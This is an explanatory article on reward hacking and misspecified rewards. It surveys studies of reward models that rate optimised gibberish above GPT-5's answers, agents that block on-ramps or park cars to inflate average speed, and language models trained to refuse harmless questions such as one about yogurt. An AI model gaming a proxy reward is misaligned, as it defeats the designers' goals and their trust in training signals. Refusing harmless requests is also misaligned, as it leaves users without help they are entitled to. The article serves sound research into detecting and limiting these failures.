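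Using a larger reward model does not reliably fix the problem. Tien and colleagues measured how far a learned reward was from the true one with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the situations in which they are compared. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.21 versus 0.23), but further from it in the situations that trained policies reached (0.71 versus 0.60).

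Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training solved the problem in the Pong experiment, but it didn't in a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues. They added comparisons of the newest policy's runs over 50 rounds, and the policy stayed poor while test error stayed low. They also penalised the agent for straying from the situations in the training data, using a second network, fixed in advance, to estimate how far it had strayed. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent now had two networks to exploit.

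### The same data, different rewards

If several rewards fit the data, retraining with a different random seed should sometimes produce a different one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to study this. In some, the agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, even though an agent can calm the water by standing still anywhere.

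With the standard method, the learned reward favored reaching the goal on some seeds and the misleading feature on others. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five seeds. Most of the difference between methods came from how often the reward model learned the wrong feature, which an average over seeds doesn't show.

A learning problem is underspecified when models that do equally well on held-out data behave differently elsewhere. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured underspecification in reward models for text. They pretrained five copies of a language model on general text, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same feedback. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, which scored almost the same on held-out data. The largest models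 for judging summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and used each reward model to pick the best. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant's replies. Reward models with other pretraining seeds also scored the winner significantly lower than the model that had picked it. This showed that even choosing among 16 answers turned up some that one model overrated, which the different picks alone would not show, since several answers could have been about equally good. When they trained a policy against one of the reward models, the models' scores for its summaries diverged further as training went on, and using larger reward models did not eliminate the differences.

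Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed with each other more, but they also tended to overrate the same answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

Such disagreements can be large. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same answers, and the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 on each of four benchmark sets. That is a typical spread of at least 2 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2-point gap between two answers means an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one. The gaps between answers also differed from model to model, so different zero points alone don't explain the variance.

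Sometimes two reward models disagree about whether an answer is good at all. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models that refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" when training gave heavy weight to harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals a positive score, while a second harmlessness model, kept out of training, gave them a negative one. The problem did not arise on a data set of harmful prompts, where refusing was the right answer, so a test on those prompts alone would not have revealed it.

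Held-out accuracy can still be useful, but its usefulness depends heavily on which data is held out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved the language models trained on them. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, was negatively correlated with that improvement. Accuracy on prompts like those used to train the policy predicted it much better. In simulated control tasks, fitting the feedback better may not improve the policy at all. Across 12 such tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that reward models with markedly different fits to the preferences led to policies that performed about equally well.

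### What a low error guarantees

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain why it is not enough for a reward model to be accurate on average. Optimisation steers towards behaviour that the model overrates, so the error that matters is the model's error on the behaviour the optimiser ends up with.

A short calculation makes this exact. Let $x$ be one complete run, $r(x)$ its true return and $\hat r(x)$ its learned return. Suppose that the test runs occur with probabilities $P_0(x)$, and that the average size of the error $|\hat r(x) - r(x)|$ over them is $E_0$. A policy $\pi$ produces runs with other probabilities, $P_\pi(x)$. Its average error $E_\pi$ obeys

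$$E_\pi \le C_\pi E_0, \qquad C_\pi = \max_x \frac{P_\pi(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

$C_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all runs, between how often the policy produces a run and how often that run occurs in the test data. If the policy does something that never occurs in the test data, $C_\pi$ is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy by the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best by the learned reward. The learned reward can undervalue $\pi^*$ by at most $E_{\pi^*}$ and overvalue $\hat\pi$ by at most $E_{\hat\pi}$. Since $\hat\pi$ came out ahead, the true value it gives up is at most the sum:

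$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le E_{\pi^*} + E_{\hat\pi} \le (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,E_0$$

So a low test error guarantees a good policy if the test data include the behaviour of both policies often enough. Designers can often arrange this for good behaviour, as Tien and colleagues did by including the expert's runs in their data. They could not do the same for $\hat\pi$, because nobody knows what it will do until it has been trained.

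A low average test error guarantees little about behaviour that is rare in the test runs. Suppose a certain kind of run makes up one in 10,000 of the test runs, and the learned reward overrates it by 100 points. This adds only 0.01 to the average error, but a policy that produces only such runs is overrated by 100 points on every run.

The calculation also assumes that we know the size of the errors, which preference data don't supply directly. Accuracy measures only how often the reward model ranks two runs in the right order. For example, suppose three possible runs have true returns of 0, 2 and 3, and a reward model gives them 0, 2 and 100. Its accuracy is 100%, even on a test of every possible pair. But suppose the agent can either take the middle run for certain or accept a gamble with a 10% chance of the best run and a 90% chance of the worst. The agent gambles, because the gamble is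 worth 10 under the learned reward, although it is worth only 0.3 under the true reward.

### High scores for gibberish

An optimiser has far more possible outputs to search in language than in controlling a robot arm. Almost every possible string of characters is nonsense that no one would submit for comparison, so the feedback contains hardly any of it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched the possible strings for text that reward models would overrate. Their main target was a reward model built on Meta's Llama that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, and they repeated the work on one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

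They ran two versions of reinforcement learning for each target, with the reward model's score as the only feedback. They compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts and with random text. The two reward models use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Mean score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
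| Random text | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish, first version | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, second version | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The Llama-based reward model scored 97.6% of the gibberish responses in the first version above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and all 800 in the second. For the Qwen-based model, the figures were 97.9% and 92.9%, respectively. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated programming terms, mixed with fragments of several languages and stray punctuation. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies odds of about 500,000 to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

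The models don't reward all unfamiliar text. They give most nonsense, including random text, low scores, as they should, so a test with random strings would have been reassuring. The strings they overrate are rare, but optimisation found them. Before training, the second version's output averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and about 1% of it beat GPT-5.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues shows that a reward model can rank first on a benchmark and still make enormous errors elsewhere. It does not show that ordinary training would make an assistant produce gibberish, because they transformed the text so that it was no longer language before the reward model scored it, and they left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

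Those errors can also be hard to find by inspection. In the first version against the Llama-based model, responses cut off at 1,792 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) scored only about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers. The same responses averaged more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

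## Is there any proxy that is always safe to optimise?

Nobody would have thought to collect feedback on the gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers. Wider feedback and harder tests would remove some errors of this kind, but a learned reward will always differ from the true reward somewhere. Skalse and colleagues asked when such differences are harmless, meaning that an agent can never lower the true reward by raising the proxy. They proved that if an agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value.

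### A robot with three rooms to clean

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. That gives eight policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. Each room has a reward, and the robot's total reward is the sum over the rooms it cleans. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1].

A designer might leave out the kitchen and use the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The robot may then never clean the kitchen, but no change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. To raise the proxy, the robot has to clean more of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true reward, while skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1. With the proxy [1, 0, 0], a change can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises this proxy from 0 to 1 but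 lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

Another shortcut is to round off the rewards. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] counts clean rooms. This is safe because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, a higher score than the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues conclude, roughly, that a designer can omit details if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. They found no simple rule that settles every case, so the designer has to compare every set of rooms with every other set. Three rooms give 28 pairs to check, and 20 rooms would give about 550 billion.

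### The definition

Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the values of a policy under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreements, so two policies may tie under the proxy but not under the owner's reward, or the other way round.

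The definition covers any switch between policies that would raise proxy reward and lower true reward, whether or not a training algorithm would ever make that switch. Skalse and colleagues chose this deliberately, because reinforcement learning often stalls at a mediocre policy and sometimes jumps to a very different one. They mention an agent that made the HalfCheetah runner cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulator.

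Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting. Equivalent rewards rank all the policies in the same order, so a designer loses nothing by optimising one instead of the other. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so optimising it can't steer an agent towards worse policies or better ones. For the robot's eight policies, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial, so it is a useful safe proxy.

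A simplification is a stricter kind of safe proxy. It may turn some of the true reward's preferences into ties, but it must keep all existing ties and reverse no preferences. Counting rooms is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it ranks a clean attic above a clean kitchen when the owner values them equally.

### What a coin toss does to a safe proxy

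The proxy [1, 1, 0] stops being safe if the robot can also decide at random whether to clean a room. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average it earns 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward. If it instead skips the kitchen and always cleans the attic, it earns 1 from each, so the proxy rises by 0.5 while the true reward falls by 0.5.

Such trades exist because the value of a policy is linear in its visit counts. The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Suppose an agent walks for two steps and then cleans, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its visit count for walking is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ and for cleaning it is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If each step of walking costs 0.1 and cleaning earns 1, the return is $-0.19 + 0.81 = 0.62$. In general,

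$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

A policy's total reward is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. So if one policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two others, its total reward is also halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function.

The smallest example that shows the consequences has one state, three actions and a single decision, so the visit counts are the probabilities of the three actions. Let the true reward be (1, 0.5, 0) and the proxy (1, 0, 0).

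| Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The proxy does not reverse the true order of any two of the three deterministic policies. It only scores the middle and last actions equally, although the middle one is better. But it ranks the mixture (0.5, 0, 0.5) above (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the true reward reverses that order.

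It's easy to find more such pairs. Under the true reward, the middle action is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between the best action and the worst, but under the proxy it is only as good as the worst. The proxy therefore ranks the middle action below any gamble that gives the best action with a probability between 0 and 0.5 and otherwise the worst, while the true reward ranks it above. To prevent this, the proxy would have to place the middle action exactly halfway between the other two, as (11, 6, 1) does, but that proxy is the true reward with a different unit and zero.

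Skalse and colleagues use this argument as a short proof for agents that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Most reinforcement learners instead choose again at every step, based on their current state, so they need a different proof. In a hallway, for example, a single toss at the start sends the agent all the way left or all the way right, while a toss at every step sends it back and forth.

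### The main theorem

Their Theorem 1 shows that two reward functions are equivalent if neither is trivial and they are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set. Such a set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. The set of all policies qualifies.

The three-action example shows why. Its policies form a triangle, with one action at each corner and the mixtures in between. Policies with the same true reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different true rewards are parallel. The proxy has its own set of parallel lines. Any policy inside the triangle lies on one line from each set. If the two lines cross, they divide the area around that policy into four wedges. Two of the wedges contain policies that are better by one reward and worse by the other, so each of these forms a hackable pair with the original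 policy.

The only way to avoid this is for the two lines to coincide. Each reward's lines are straight and parallel, so the two sets of lines then coincide everywhere, and policies tied under one reward are also tied under the other. The two rewards rank all the policies in the same order if they rise in the same direction across the triangle, and rank every untied pair in opposite orders if they rise in opposite directions.

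With more states and actions, the lines become flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions, but the argument is the same. The harder step is to show that the visit counts can change in every direction the environment permits, because an agent controls them only indirectly. Skalse and colleagues consider policies that take every action with positive probability and therefore reach every state. You can recover such a policy from its visit counts by dividing the count for each action in a state by the total for that state. Different policies therefore have different visit counts, and a result from topology guarantees that small changes to the policy can produce any small change the environment permits in the visit counts.

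*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using calculus. At each policy, it compares the directions in which the two values rise fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. Otherwise, the rewards are equivalent. The proof also covers an agent that has the right reward but can rank two policies in the wrong order because its model of how the world responds to its actions is faulty.

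Besides changing the reward's unit and zero, a designer can use potential shaping to produce an equivalent reward. This technique assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which the agent doesn't control, so they can guide a learner without changing the order of the policies. However, this only helps a designer who already has the true reward.

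### Good policies and nearly deterministic ones

The theorem applies even if we ignore reversals among bad policies, on the grounds that a competent learner won't end up with any of them. Skalse and colleagues considered the set of policies whose value is within some small amount of the best. They also considered the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, with a little randomness left for exploration. The theorem applies to both because each contains an open set, however small the tolerance.

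In the three-action example, the policies (0.92, 0, 0.08) and (0.91, 0.09, 0) both score within 0.1 of the best possible proxy reward. The first earns 0.92 under both the proxy and the true reward. The second earns slightly less under the proxy, 0.91, but its true reward is higher, at 0.955. Both policies also take one action more than 90% of the time, so this pair is a reversal in both restricted sets.

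Switching between these two policies lowers the true reward by only 0.035, compared with 0.2 for the mixtures in the table. In this example, the largest possible loss shrinks as the tolerance does, because the proxy and the true reward agree on the best action. The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists but puts no lower limit on its size.

A perfect optimiser would do no harm here, since it would go straight to the first action. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any policy, a reward function that gives 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for all others makes that policy optimal. So a proxy can have the right optimal policy and still rank some of the policies along the way wrongly. Such a proxy is little help to a designer who doesn't know the best policy in advance or can't rely on training to find it.

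### When there are only finitely many policies

The wedge argument works only if some policy has neighbours in every direction. No policy in a finite set does, and Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that useful safe proxies exist for such sets. The deterministic policies in any finite environment form a finite set.

We can see why by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, which eventually reverses every preference. The first preference to change must become a tie before it reverses. At that point the reward is unhackable, because no preference has reversed yet, but it is no longer equivalent to the original. In the three-action example, we can start by lowering the middle reward from 0.5. At 0, the middle action ties with the last, which gives the proxy (1, 0, 0). At −0.1, the proxy prefers the worst action to the middle one, so the pair is hackable.

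The theorem as published in 2022 was slightly too broad. It required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. But if there are just two policies, any proxy must be equivalent (it prefers the same policy as the true reward), hackable (it prefers the other one) or trivial (it is indifferent). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same problem arises whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, and adds the condition that they must not. For example, suppose three policies choose between the best and worst actions and pick the best with probability 0, 0.5 and 1. Any proxy that ties two of them ties all three. The visit counts of the three deterministic policies are the corners of a triangle, so those policies meet the new condition. The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight that leaves the wider conclusions intact.

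Theorem 3 states when a simplification exists. This condition is harder to meet because a simplification must also keep every tie in the true reward. Suppose that (1, 0, 0) is now the true reward and an agent has only the three deterministic policies. A simplification must keep the tie between the last two actions and add at least one more, but any further tie makes all three equal, so only the trivial simplification remains. A true reward with more ties among varied behaviours leaves less room for simplification.

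A tie between two policies can also force other ties. If a proxy gives no extra reward for cleaning the attic when the other rooms are clean, it must give the attic a reward of 0, so it gives no extra reward for cleaning it when the rest of the house is dirty either. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. For one ranking of the four, they found that a reward could give the two worst policies equal value, but could give the middle two equal value only by making all four equal.

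A proxy can be safe on one infinite set of policies that contains no open set and hackable on another. If an agent can choose either the best of three actions or any mixture of the other two, the proxy (1, 0, 0) is safe because it gives the best action 1 and every mixture 0. The same proxy is hackable if the agent can instead choose the middle action or any mixture of the best and the worst.

The results for finite sets offer limited help in practice. They guarantee that a safe proxy exists, but a designer would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies to recognise it. They also don't cover most modern training, which adjusts probabilities continuously, or language models, which normally pick their words at random from a distribution. The guarantee does not hold for an agent with a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a finite set of three policies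 on which all the models are equivalent, so no non-equivalent pair of models can be unexploitable.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deploying it. The theorem supports the claim that learned rewards are hackable, because an unhackable one would have to match the relative value of every behaviour exactly, which can't realistically be expected of a network fitted to a finite amount of noisy feedback.

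They draw a similar lesson for rewards that describe a narrow task. If a designer rewards a robot only for washing dishes, the reward leaves out other things people value, including what happens to the furniture and the people in the kitchen. It is therefore a proxy for something much broader, and unless the two happen to be equivalent, some way of washing more dishes makes things worse overall.

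Skalse and colleagues note that optimising a hackable reward does not necessarily do harm. Their definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair among infinitely many policies. The definition also treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, although the two directions are not equally worrying. A dishwashing robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, but it is very unlikely to stumble on this while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is more of a concern, because an agent may show it early in training. The designers might then come to trust the proxy, only for the true reward to fall as training continues.

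In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, the fully trained learner kept going to the green square after its caregiver left, which shows that a hackable reward can work. The learner's ISR model was almost certainly hackable, since no network copies a reward perfectly. Suppose the model's only error were a bonus of 0.001 for turning on the spot. It would then score spinning for a whole episode at 0.02, and standing still except for one four-move trip to the square every thousand episodes at an average of 0.00022. The caregiver would prefer the rare trips. But a learner that goes to the square regularly earns far more than either, so training would not favour spinning.

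This suggests setting a tolerance and ignoring reversals below it, and Skalse and colleagues propose work along these lines. A short calculation shows what it would take. If the proxy is never wrong by more than $c$ for any action in any state, it misjudges the value of a policy by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. When the proxy ranks one policy above another, the preferred policy can therefore be worse by the true reward by at most

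$$\frac{2c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.2. So a reward that is almost right everywhere is almost safe to optimise. But $c$ is the largest error over all states and actions, and it can be large even when the average test error is low.

Errors in a world model can do more harm than errors in a reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar limit for rewards between 0 and 1. Its simplest version allows reversals of up to about 100 times the model's error with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to about 10,000 times with 0.99. That is a hundredfold increase, while the limit on reversals from a faulty reward grows only tenfold over the same range.

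### Judging a policy against one you already trust

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers the most developed alternative. It argues that a definition is too restrictive to be useful if it counts only a rescaled copy of the true reward as unhackable. It also finds that assuming a limit on the proxy's largest error doesn't fit real cases, because proxies that agents hack can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

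They want a definition of reward hacking to separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the goal. Training an agent on the true reward with its sign reversed will produce a terrible result, but calling this reward hacking seems wrong because nobody would have chosen that reward as a proxy. They also want the definition to say how bad the outcome has to be, since a mediocre policy isn't necessarily a hack.

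Both parts of their answer use a base policy, which is some existing behaviour such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

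The proxy itself is hackable if an optimal policy for it does this.

Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles. The designer uses average speed as a proxy, which is sensible for normal driving because people get home sooner when traffic moves faster. But an agent trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Average speed went up because highway traffic moved freely, but the cars on the ramps never got home. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving didn't show that the correlation between average speed and the true reward would break.

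This definition fits learned rewards well. People usually give feedback on the behaviour of a base policy, and a reward model that does well on held-out data from that policy will normally correlate with the true reward on its behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, including one with a language model. In each, optimising the proxy without restraint left the true reward below that of the base policy. They also use the definition to derive a penalty for departing from the base policy's behaviour.

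The three-action example shows where the two definitions disagree. The actions have true rewards (1, 0.5, 0), and the base policy takes them with probabilities (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), so it almost never takes the worst action. Its expected true reward is 0.745. The table compares four proxies for the true reward, with random policies allowed under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

| Reward used in training | Hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition | Correlation under the base policy | True reward after full optimisation | Hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition |
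|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | No | 1 | 1 | No |
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | 0.98 | 1 | No |
| (1, 0.5, 2) | Yes | 0.73 | 0 | Yes |
| (−1, −0.5, 0) | Yes | −1 | 0 | Not a proxy |

The reward (1, 0, 0) is hackable only because of mixtures that a good optimiser will move past, and Laidlaw and colleagues would accept it. The reward (1, 0.5, 2) resembles the case of the robot claw that blocked the camera, because it is correct about everything the base policy normally does and badly wrong about something the base policy hardly ever does. It is hackable under both definitions, but only the one based on correlation also explains why a designer would have chosen it.

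The drawback is that whether a reward counts as a proxy now depends on the base policy. If that policy took the worst action 10% of the time instead of 1%, with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the correlation for the reward (1, 0.5, 2) would be slightly negative. That reward would then no longer count as a proxy, so the same disastrous result would no longer count as reward hacking.

Whether optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking also depends on the base policy. Suppose the designer uses the proxy (0.5, 1, 0), which leads the agent to choose the middle action and earn a true reward of 0.5. This is an improvement if the base policy is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which earns 0.4, but a hack if it is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which earns 0.65. The proxy is positively correlated with the true reward in both cases.

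A fixed pass mark can also miss a decline during training. Suppose a policy starts at a true reward of 0.745, climbs to 0.95 and then slips to 0.8, while the proxy rises throughout. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because the policy never falls below the base policy's true reward. Under the definition in Skalse and colleagues, the fall from 0.95 to 0.8 is a reversal, which a designer would want to know about. This stricter definition is useful for checking whether a proxy could ever mislead anyone, while the definition in Laidlaw and colleagues is useful for checking whether training on the proxy was worse than keeping the base policy.

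### How much harm does a hack do?

Neither definition is much help in judging how serious the harm is. Hackability depends only on how two rewards order policies, so multiplying all the true rewards by a thousand doesn't change it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that we can't tell from a pair's hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. In the three-action example, a drop in true reward from 0.955 to 0.92 makes the pair hackable, although both policies may be far better than having no agent.

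They also criticise the use of a single base policy. A policy can do worse than a very good base policy without being harmful, and a single reference point can't distinguish a policy that falls just short from one that fails completely. Laidlaw and colleagues do measure changes in true reward relative to its usual spread under the base policy, which gives losses a scale, but they don't define a threshold at which a loss becomes a disaster.

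Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two reference points. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what happens if no one deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

In their small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5, because it has removed half of the baseline value.

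They chose the orthogonal value over the worst possible outcome because an agent with a bad proxy isn't trying to do harm. Their example is a player who has spent a long time building a city in the game Minecraft. If an agent with an unrelated goal takes the world apart, the player may be left with a jumble of blocks. For a player with a phobia of spiders, the worst case would be a city of giant spiders, but an agent would be unlikely to build that by accident.

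The scale is hard to use because the orthogonal value formally depends on the shortest computer program that can describe a course of events unrelated to people's preferences, and therefore on the choice of programming language. Marklund and colleagues calculate it exactly only in the grid world, where they admit that the drop to 0 isn't obviously a catastrophe. For Minecraft, they argue informally that any sufficiently short program would describe a world without the city.

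## Do more capable agents stray further from the intended goal?

A hackable proxy does no harm until an agent finds behaviour that the proxy overrates. Better agents search more effectively, so they might find such behaviour more often. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of differing ability on nine flawed proxies and tracked the true reward separately. On five of the nine, larger agents earned less true reward than smaller ones, and in four of those five cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. Findings from 2025 and 2026 studies of language models conflict on whether larger models hack more.

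### Nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, an agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID simulation, it sees each day's test results for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and then tightens, loosens or keeps the current level of restrictions, out of five. In the glucose simulation, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

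They wrote the proxies by hand and sorted the errors into three types. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes everything that matters but gives part of it too much or too little weight, as when a traffic reward has too small a penalty for changing lanes. It has the wrong concept if it measures something other than what the designer cares about, such as average speed instead of commuting time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right quantity only in some places or at some times. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

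| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall in larger agents? | Did behaviour change suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
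| COVID | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Wrong weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Wrong concept | Yes | No |

Proxies with the wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and proxies with the wrong concepts did harm in three out of four. Nine hand-picked cases can't support a general ranking of these errors, but the difference makes sense. A proxy with the wrong weights still penalises everything the designer dislikes, though too lightly, while one that ignores political cost does nothing to limit it.

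### Four ways to make an agent more capable

Pan and colleagues define a more capable agent as one that can effectively search a wider range of policies. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation. The table above shows the results as the networks grew.

They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one simulation. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The table lists this proxy as harmless because larger networks did no worse on it, so "five out of nine" understates how many proxies could do damage.

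The traffic simulation rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and making that step smaller let the agent drive more precisely. In the COVID simulation, testing more of the population gave the agent a better picture of the epidemic. In both cases the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell, though only slightly for COVID. This isn't quite reward hacking, since the agent gained no proxy reward. But when a proxy scores two policies equally, the agent has no reason to choose the one the designer prefers, and a more capable agent can carry out more policies that match the preferred one on the proxy but have a lower true reward.

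### The car that never merges

The clearest sudden change in behavior came in a task where cars merge from a ramp onto a highway. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' example of the blocked on-ramps, the reward used average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so highway traffic never had to slow down.

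Some invented numbers show how the two measures come apart. Suppose 20 ordinary cars and one car controlled by the agent each have a kilometre to travel. If the agent's car merges, all 21 drive at 25 m/s and every commute takes 40 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 m/s and take 33.3 seconds each. The average speed rises from 25 m/s to

$$\frac{20 \times 30 + 1 \times 0}{21} \approx 28.6 \text{ m/s}$$

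The stopped car never arrives, so its commute has no natural length. If we count it as 600 seconds, the average commute rises from 40 seconds to

$$\frac{20 \times 33.3 + 600}{21} \approx 60 \text{ s}$$

The choice of 600 seconds hardly matters, because any value above about 173 seconds makes the average commute longer than before. The proxy fails because a car's speed can't fall below zero, so stopping one car lowers the average speed by only 1.2 m/s, but the delay to that car can grow without limit. The other 20 cars add 4.8 m/s to the average by going faster.

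Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. At some threshold of capability, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. A trend line through the smaller networks' results would not have predicted the drop. It is less clear why size should matter here, since even a tiny network can learn to brake. Larger networks may have made it easier for training to find the policy, but this explanation remains unconfirmed by the experiment.

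### Whose goal is the true reward?

The COVID case is harder to judge. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy. The policy scored badly because the true reward also includes a political cost, on the grounds that restrictions without visible signs of infection may cause unrest.

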